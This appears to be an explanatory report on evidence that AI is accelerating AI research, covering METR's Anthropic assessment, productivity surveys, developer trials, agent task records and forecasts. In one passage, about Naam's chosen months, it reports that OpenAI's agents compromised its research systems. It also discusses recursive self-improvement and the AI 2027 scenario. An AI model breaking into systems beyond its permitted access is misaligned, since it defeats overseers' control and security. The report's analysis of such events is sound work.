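Algorithmic progress can also include one-time gains. DeepSeek added a stage of RL that cost 3.75% as much as pre-training and got a much more capable model for almost the same total cost. By the usual definition, that is a large improvement in efficiency, but a company can introduce RL only once. Part of the sixfold estimate may therefore be the same one-time gain that the argument from a low base describes. The estimate is also an average over several years, so it doesn't show whether the yearly gains are growing.

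The fall in OpenAI's losses is harder to explain this way, because it happened in pre-training and began more than a year after reasoning models appeared. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's help with the research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

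## Evidence from inside AI companies that AI speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this makes research faster, each generation of models helps produce the next one sooner, and progress could keep accelerating without larger budgets. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, although The Indian Express reserves the term for an AI system that develops its own successor without human help. The public sees only the finished models, so direct evidence of this feedback loop has to come from inside the companies. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

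### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, called off a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

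The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic calculated that scores had risen about 13.6 points a year across its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. If that was the rate before October 2025, the rate since then is about 26 points a year, with an interval from 20 to 38.

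METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects doubts about whether AECI is a good measure. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Members of the team disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project came to hold this view. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not confirming what they already believed.

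METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace of progress has doubled, that means other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew.

The 1.7 figure is relative to Anthropic's earlier pace, when staff already had some help from AI, so AI's total contribution compared with having no AI should be larger. Anthropic's risk report in August had been more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it described research as significantly faster because of AI, but the company did not yet believe research was twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration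 that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the removed material included estimates of how much training had sped up, the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. The remaining evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is much stronger than the remaining evidence that AI is the main cause.

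Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because METR reports that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together.

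### Why unreleased models matter

The newest models in METR's analysis are not public. They are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and they finished training between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports. In the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae.

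Without them, the record looks like a single jump. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was 5.8 points above its old trend line, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line.

But a single jump should raise the average rate less as the period gets longer. Suppose Anthropic had gained those 5.8 points once and otherwise kept to 13.6 points a year. Its average rate would have been about 1.9 times the old one six months after October 2025, and about 1.4 times after a full year. The estimate instead rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the latest models. This favours a lasting change of rate, although the rise is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

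The dates have to be comparable too. A model usually finishes training some time before its release. If analysts dated old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, which came two months before release, a true ratio of 1.6 would appear as 1.9.

Epoch AI's public record fits a straight line up to September 2026, which is compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic. The record follows the best model from any company. Anthropic started three points behind it in September 2025 and then gained about 22 points a year, against 15 for the record, so its faster progress could not raise the record until it caught up roughly five months later. Between March and June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the extra speed would have added only about two points, which is within the usual scatter.

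Anthropic had still not released its strongest models by the time the gap should have become visible. The first public result that looks anomalous is Claude Fable 5.2's borderline score in November.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

After the Mythos release, Todd raised the possibility that Anthropic might simply have been catching up with its competitors. Copying methods that others have shown to work is easier than inventing them. But Anthropic trailed by only three points, about a quarter of the 12 extra points it gained in a year at the faster rate. Catching up also can't explain progress beyond its competitors, and Fable 5.2 took first place on the index.

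METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow. One check is to compare Anthropic's newer rate with the industry's rate instead of its own old one. The two indices use similar units, and Anthropic's 26 points a year is still about 1.7 times the industry's 15. The industry's rate before April 2024 was also lower than Anthropic's old rate, so the baseline doesn't look slow by that standard either. Subtracting both this effect and the catching up from METR's figure would count some of the same effect twice, since Anthropic was behind partly because of its slower progress.

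The speed-up might also reflect Anthropic becoming better at its own tests. On Epoch AI's independent index, the progress of Anthropic's public models also sped up, by a factor of about 1.7, so the speed-up isn't peculiar to Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. This is only a partial control, because both indices depend on tasks with easily checked answers, and training aimed at such tasks would raise both.

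Records of real work would be a better control. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's records that benchmarks exaggerate practical progress, but makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has released less. Benchmarks could also understate progress. METR found signs that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The last group of explanations concerns resources. Anthropic may have progressed faster because it spent more on training, hired more people or ran more experiments. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, because it had the company's figures and the growth of training compute had not sped up. The growth rate matters more than the amount, because a company that increases its training compute fourfold every year should make a similar gain each year on a scale such as AECI. Training compute would make the line steeper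 only if it grew faster, say eightfold a year.

Todd suggested that an unusually large increase in compute produced the Mythos jump, since the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and might have been about five times larger. That could be true even if average compute growth over several years stayed the same, because companies often increase model size in large steps. Kaplan said that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, which also makes a general surge in training compute less likely.

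Hiring is harder to rule out from public information. Xataka mentions it as a possible contributor, and METR saw Anthropic's staff numbers, but not every reader can. Adding researchers usually brings diminishing returns, because they need managing and compete for the same chips. If doubling the staff raised output by 40%, Anthropic would need about four times as many people to double its pace, on top of its normal growth. METR had expected any marked acceleration to require a remarkable increase like this in some input other than compute. Extensive use of AI is also such an input, and METR guesses that it accounts for about four-fifths of the speed-up, leaving about a fifth for hiring and everything else.

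The evidence for a doubling so far comes from one company, and OpenAI's results give some reason for caution. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, but its best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose no faster after GPT-5 than before. If using AI for research were enough to double a company's pace, we would expect some sign of it in those scores. OpenAI's pre-training loss did start to fall much faster in February 2026, so the effect may still show up in its benchmark scores.

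### What staff report about their own work

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR. In informal polls in October, those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that figure a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

According to Infobae, METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the pace of a company. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

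The wording of the question matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and coding. The article calls a gain of this kind very unlikely.

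People may be reporting how much more they produce rather than how much more useful research they do. A researcher who used to make one chart by hand may now ask a model for 12. The researcher would have made the most useful chart anyway, and the other 11 are worth less, so they could honestly answer "12 times" even if the gain in useful research is much smaller.

Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day for the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. A model can write longer programs than a person would, or programs that nobody would otherwise have needed. Still, Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the amount of code they write, so they have one less reason to pad it.

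Estimates from outside the company were far lower in early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic before the announcement of Mythos. Engineering is only part of research, and if it took up half of the work, making it 1.6 times as fast would make research as a whole about 1.2 times as fast. On these figures, AI can't have caused most of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 and early 2026, which fits METR's view that other causes were important at first.

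### Why faster work doesn't speed up research equally

The gap between 12 times and twice is smaller than it looks, because AI speeds up only some of the work in research. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of coding and five of waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take five days, so output would at most double.

The general formula is

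overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k),

where p is the share of the original time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example, p is 0.5 and k is infinite, which gives 1/0.5 = 2.

The formula shows how both figures from Anthropic could be right. If the staff's figure of 12 is accurate for 55% of the research process, and the other 45% takes as long as before, the company's overall pace doubles. Further increases in k matter less and less. With the same share, raising k from six to 12 increases the overall speed-up only from 1.83 to 2, so the doubling in self-reported productivity since Mythos 5 would have made Anthropic's research about 9% faster.

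Increasing p has much more effect. With k held at 12, the overall speed-up would reach 4 if AI affected 82% of the process, and 8 if it affected 95%. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends mainly on whether AI takes over kinds of work that people still do.

According to the staff METR interviewed, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It doesn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Mowshowitz reports that Todd projected from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. If companies automate the easiest work first, automation should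 slow before it reaches those levels.

The formula is too rigid in treating the time needed for each part as fixed. A company with plenty of cheap labour and few chips can have its researchers spend longer designing each experiment, or test an idea on a small model before paying for a large run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI research as a combination of cognitive labour and computing power for experiments. The question is how well more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

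Economists express this with an elasticity of substitution. A standard formula for research output, with equal weight on both inputs, is

output = (½ × Lʳ + ½ × Cʳ)^(1/r),

where L is labour, C is compute and r sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r). Both inputs start at 1. The table keeps compute at 1 and increases labour, including the work that AI does. For an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.

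| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 12 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.5 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as the project with instant coding. Below 1, labour and compute are complements, so a fixed amount of compute eventually limits research however much labour AI provides. At 1 or above, adding labour alone can keep raising output.

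The values in the middle column range only from 1.8 to 3.5, while those in the last column range from 2 to infinity. METR's estimate of the current speed-up, about 2 with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, is compatible with nearly all of these cases, so it gives very little information about the eventual limit.

Companies also keep adding compute by buying chips, and a more efficient algorithm lets them run the same experiment with fewer operations. Models that choose better experiments would also get more out of the same chips. But some findings hold only at the largest scale, and testing those requires an expensive run.

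### When a speed-up feeds itself

In the 1960s, long before language models, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion", as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* recounts. Economists have begun to work out when that would happen. METR (2026) introduces one such paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which two METR researchers and seven other economists go through a series of simple models.

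The basic condition fits in a short equation. Let T be the time a company needs to double the efficiency of its AI algorithms. Each doubling gives it better models, which make its research s times as fast. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes d times as much research. Then

next doubling time = T × d/s.

If s is larger than d, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and the speed-up is self-reinforcing. If d is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI keeps making researchers more productive. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

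The table gives the months needed for five successive doublings if the first takes 12 months and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. In the last column, a bottleneck limits research to at most twice its starting speed.

| Doubling | Next one 1.25 times as hard | Next one 1.8 times as hard | 1.25 times as hard, with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10 | 14.4 | 10 |
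| Third | 8.3 | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 20.7 | 11.7 |
| Fifth | 5.8 | 24.9 | 14.6 |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. Some limit would have to take effect before then, but a great deal could change first. In the second case, the feedback is too weak to keep up with the growing difficulty.

The bottleneck case is the most useful for judging Anthropic. Progress speeds up for two doublings, almost exactly as in the runaway case, and then becomes slower than it was at the start. Someone who saw only the first two or three doublings could not tell which case applied. A year of faster progress at Anthropic is therefore evidence that AI can speed up research, but it does little to show whether the speedup will last.

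These calculations leave out growth in chips and staff. A company that adds resources each year can keep a constant or even rising pace when d is larger than s, but progress would slow if the money ran out. Todd mentions that progress could also accelerate without any feedback. If models are learning general skills for working as agents, the length of task they can complete could grow faster than exponentially even if researchers became no more productive.

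METR looked for limits that would stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, of better algorithms, and of compute for training or experiments, and found no significant ones. It has little confidence in this assessment because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted much of the analysis. The finding covers only a year, so it does not rule out a bottleneck like the one in the table, which does not slow progress until the fourth doubling, more than two and a half years after the start.

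Mowshowitz concludes from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That requires the feedback to remain strong while AI takes over the parts of research that have so far been hardest for it. A rate that keeps rising after the change in October 2025 would be evidence for this. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, and lists them among the reasons its estimate of the speed-up might be too low.

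## Trials and records of real work

Faster progress on benchmarks matters less if it doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Timothy Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on one another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. AI's help with such work is also hard to measure because people change what they ask AI to do as it improves.

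### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran randomized trials to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. The programmers worked on their own open-source projects. They described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The programmers recorded how long each task took. Each of them did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill between people should not distort the comparison.

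The first trial ran from February to June 2025. A second began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

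A task that took 10 hours without AI would have taken about 12 hours with it in the first trial, and a little over 8 hours for the returning developers in the second.

METR considers the second set of results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

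A trial can miss the whole effect of AI if developers leave out a few tasks. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. If AI cuts two of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other eight, the total falls from 100 hours to 82. But if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, AI will appear to have no effect.

Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

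METR concludes that the second trial probably understates the benefit of AI. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The change from 19% more time with AI to 18% less is larger than chance would usually produce, if we treat the two estimates as independent. AI tools therefore probably became more helpful during 2025, at least for the returning developers.

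Two trials measure only one change, so they can't show whether the improvement was speeding up. Repeating the trial might not help, because as AI improves, developers refuse to do a larger share of their tasks without it, which increases the bias. A series of trials could show progress slowing down when it was speeding up.

METR has considered giving every developer the same tasks, which would stop developers from holding any back but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then even more of the people who rely on AI would probably decline to take part.

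### Records of tasks given to AI

AI companies can study real work without stopping anyone from using AI. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its coding agents succeeded at tasks from its own research staff between January and July. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person. A second report followed in November, with a revised method. From it, OpenAI gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

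| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

The odds of success roughly tripled in seven months, but agents did much better at some kinds of work than others. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests for code to run finished models.

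This unevenness makes the rise over time harder to interpret. Grouping tasks by length doesn't control for the kind of task, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If 40% of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for running models, agents with these success rates would complete 47% overall. If monitoring fell to 20%, the same agents would complete 36%.

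It isn't clear whether the mix of tasks has become harder or easier. OpenAI's September report describes staff delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would make agents' improvement look smaller than it is. But the report also shows marked increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates listed above, and those increases would make the improvement look larger. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing monthly success rates for each kind and length of task.

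The scoring adds uncertainty. OpenAI's September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A judge that misses these mistakes will count failures as successes.

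Human help also complicates the comparison. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents finished by themselves, so combining the two series would give a misleading trend.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). If output grows only with the square root of team size, the figure falls to about 1.3. Both figures are far below the 12 times that some Anthropic staff reported. Asking people what they would give up may produce more careful answers than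 asking for a multiple, although nobody had to make the trade.

Google has released less. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* reports from the same document that AI writes more than 75% of the code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 involved very little human input.

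Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, is more enthusiastic. Tamindir reports that he credits AI with helping to release four Gemini 4 models within seven weeks. Both accounts could be true if the slowest parts of research still take as long as before. A company can also release several models in one family without improving its best model.

### Naam's case that benchmarks exaggerate

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that graphs such as METR's are badly misleading about real work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores imply lengths of almost nine hours for OpenAI and a little over six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

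Naam calculated those longer figures from ECI scores, counting every five points as a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, rather than measuring them directly. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That comparison is between different companies' models, but it suggests a large gap even without extrapolation.

Part of the gap comes from basing task times on different people. The people METR times are new to each project, and Naam says METR thought an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If the estimates in OpenAI's and Google's records assume such an expert, and the difference is tenfold, the unexplained gaps shrink to about three and four times. At one doubling every four months, benchmarks would then be seven or eight months ahead of real work, compared with about 20 months without the correction.

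Google's larger gap may also be partly due to Gemini itself. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported before the launch that some staff found Gemini 4 less capable in daily use than its benchmark scores implied, especially at coding. Google disputed this, and another employee said the company's tests showed no such weakness. If the critics were right, the gap at Google would be weaker evidence about benchmarks in general.

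Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Google's figures cover only one period, so this part of the argument depends entirely on OpenAI's.

The success rates for March and October allow a rough check. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. The two groups of tasks, taken as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, provide enough points to draw this curve for each month. The last row of the table assumes that one request in ten was impossible, for example because the instructions were too unclear.

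| Length of task at a given success rate | March | October | Growth before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80% success on possible requests | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7 times |

A benchmark figure to compare with these is OpenAI's own version of the ECI, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At that rate, the company's models would have gained 9.6 points between March and October, enough to make the 80% horizon 3.8 times as long.

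Naam seems to be right about the 80% success level, where growth was less than half what the benchmark trend implies, even after allowing for impossible requests. At the 50% level, the length of task that agents could complete doubled about every five months, close to the four months on METR's benchmark. Agents became much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable at short ones. The gap between benchmarks and real work may therefore be widening mainly for tasks where agents have to succeed most of the time.

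The last two rows also show how much the result depends on failures the model didn't cause, such as unclear requests and broken tools. These failures limit the measured success rate, so improvement becomes harder to see as models approach that limit. Naam adjusts for this and finds that the overall conclusions hardly change, but in this rough version a 10% allowance for such failures cuts the doubling time at 80% success from about 19 months to nine. The 16 minutes in the second row includes no such adjustment, so its match with Naam's figure is a coincidence.

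The months Naam chose are another reason for caution. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure, which it later restored with new restrictions. From 7 August, it allowed its newest model, Astra, to run only in more secure research environments. Researchers may have had to use weaker models or work with fewer permissions, which could have lowered success rates even if the best models were improving as fast as before. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened.

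Early responses to Naam have not resolved these questions. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania answers a critic who had pointed to exponential growth on METR's measure and the ECI, but he uses Naam's main chart to do so, so this is not independent support. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's new, more open-ended tasks. Kapoor welcomed such tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

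### Freelance jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, launched it in October 2025 with 240 projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than about 11 hours. The AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

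The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can do only a few minutes of real work, although the evidence for that idea uses a different success rate. Freelance projects also come with a complete brief and all the necessary files, while tasks inside a company may depend on unfamiliar software and unwritten decisions.

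The rise is 3.3 in log-odds in just over a year, about twice the yearly pace on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. But the 2.5% at launch was only six of 240 projects, so the agent's true rate then could have been anywhere from about 1% to 5%, and the gain anywhere from 2.5 to 4.3. The comparison also doesn't separate better models from better harnesses, since Manus was a finished agent product built on other companies' models.

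The first and latest scores give only an average pace, so they can't show whether progress was steady or came mostly in the last few months. If the log-odds had risen at a constant rate, the best score would have been about 12% in early May 2026. A much lower score at that point would suggest acceleration, and a much higher one would suggest a slowdown.

### What customers pay

Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because companies can't easily game it. Customers are unlikely to keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, has clearly accelerated on a logarithmic scale. It grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

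A change in market share can produce the same pattern. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. If one company grows 3.5 times a year and another grows ten times, and the faster one starts with 10% of their combined revenue, the total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. Each company's growth rate stays constant, but the combined rate rises toward the faster company's as its share increases.

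Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in early 2026. Revenue tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it by 81 over a year. Todd doubts this could last, because Anthropic would run out of computing power to serve its customers. A chip shortage can therefore hold revenue back even when models are improving quickly.

Revenue can also surge when progress is steady, because customers may not pay until a model meets the standard their work requires. The delay between a new ability and the sale of products that use it varies, and competition can push the price well below the value of the work.

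Finally, revenue partly drives progress, because companies spend it on more computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. They did not determine how much came from AI's help with research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

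## Forecasts compared with what happened

Epoch AI chose its candidate curves after seeing the results they had to predict. Its September trend line, however, was a published, dated forecast that couldn't be adjusted afterwards, and Claude Fable 5.2 landed at the upper edge of its range.

A forecast that proves too low doesn't necessarily show acceleration. Suppose a quantity has doubled every four months for years, but a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven. After a year it will be 2.4 times the forecast, although its growth rate never changed. A low forecast is better evidence of acceleration if the same forecaster, using the same method, was about right for an earlier period.

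### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of the 421 people who answered. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
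|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The forecasters were also nearly right on RE-Bench, but too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too cautious about the other two. The match on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 24% while the survey was still open. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing Cybench scores that made their models look dangerous, so part of the error on that benchmark came from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what their models could do.

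Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the survey but overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion a year when they reached about $30 billion.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. She started from the trend since 2019, which gave somewhat under 20 hours, and raised that estimate slightly because recent growth might have been faster.

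The two doubling times give very different predictions from the same starting point:

| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 6 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 8 hours | 11 hours | About 16 hours or more |
| End of December 2026 | 17 hours | 46 hours | |

Cotra's median implied a doubling about every five and a half months. The four-month doubling trend that METR published later in January led to a result above her 80th percentile.

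By early March she had concluded that 24 hours was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December (Planned Obsolescence (2026)). The estimate for Opus 4.6 can't have justified this by itself, because its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes both predictions for February. She gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

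She also mentions a colleague's conjecture that very long tasks are not as hard as their length suggests, because they are easier to divide. A team can split a project that would take one person a year, but it's difficult for several people to share the work of debugging one failing test. If the conjecture is right, an AI that can manage a few weeks of work could manage much longer projects with little further improvement. The time horizon would then rise sharply even if the underlying ability improved at a constant rate, so a horizon of 100 hours would be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

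Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index came much closer. The record stood at 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, or about 171 after allowing for the possible change of scale. That is two to five points above her forecast, or between six weeks and four months of progress at the old rate. For the index she used the faster rate seen since 2024, but for time horizons she relied mainly on the slower trend since 2019. Much of her error on time horizons therefore came from choosing the older trend, not from a new speed-up in 2026.

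Cotra also named five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about a 20% chance. She checked all ten in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had done at least two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. She counted one of the harder tasks, a publishable mathematics paper, as achieved in spirit because AI had proved enough new theorems. She found no clear example of AI organising a child's birthday party, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

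Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, and two AI models did much of the checking.

### How fast reality has followed AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about three years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has graded it twice. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

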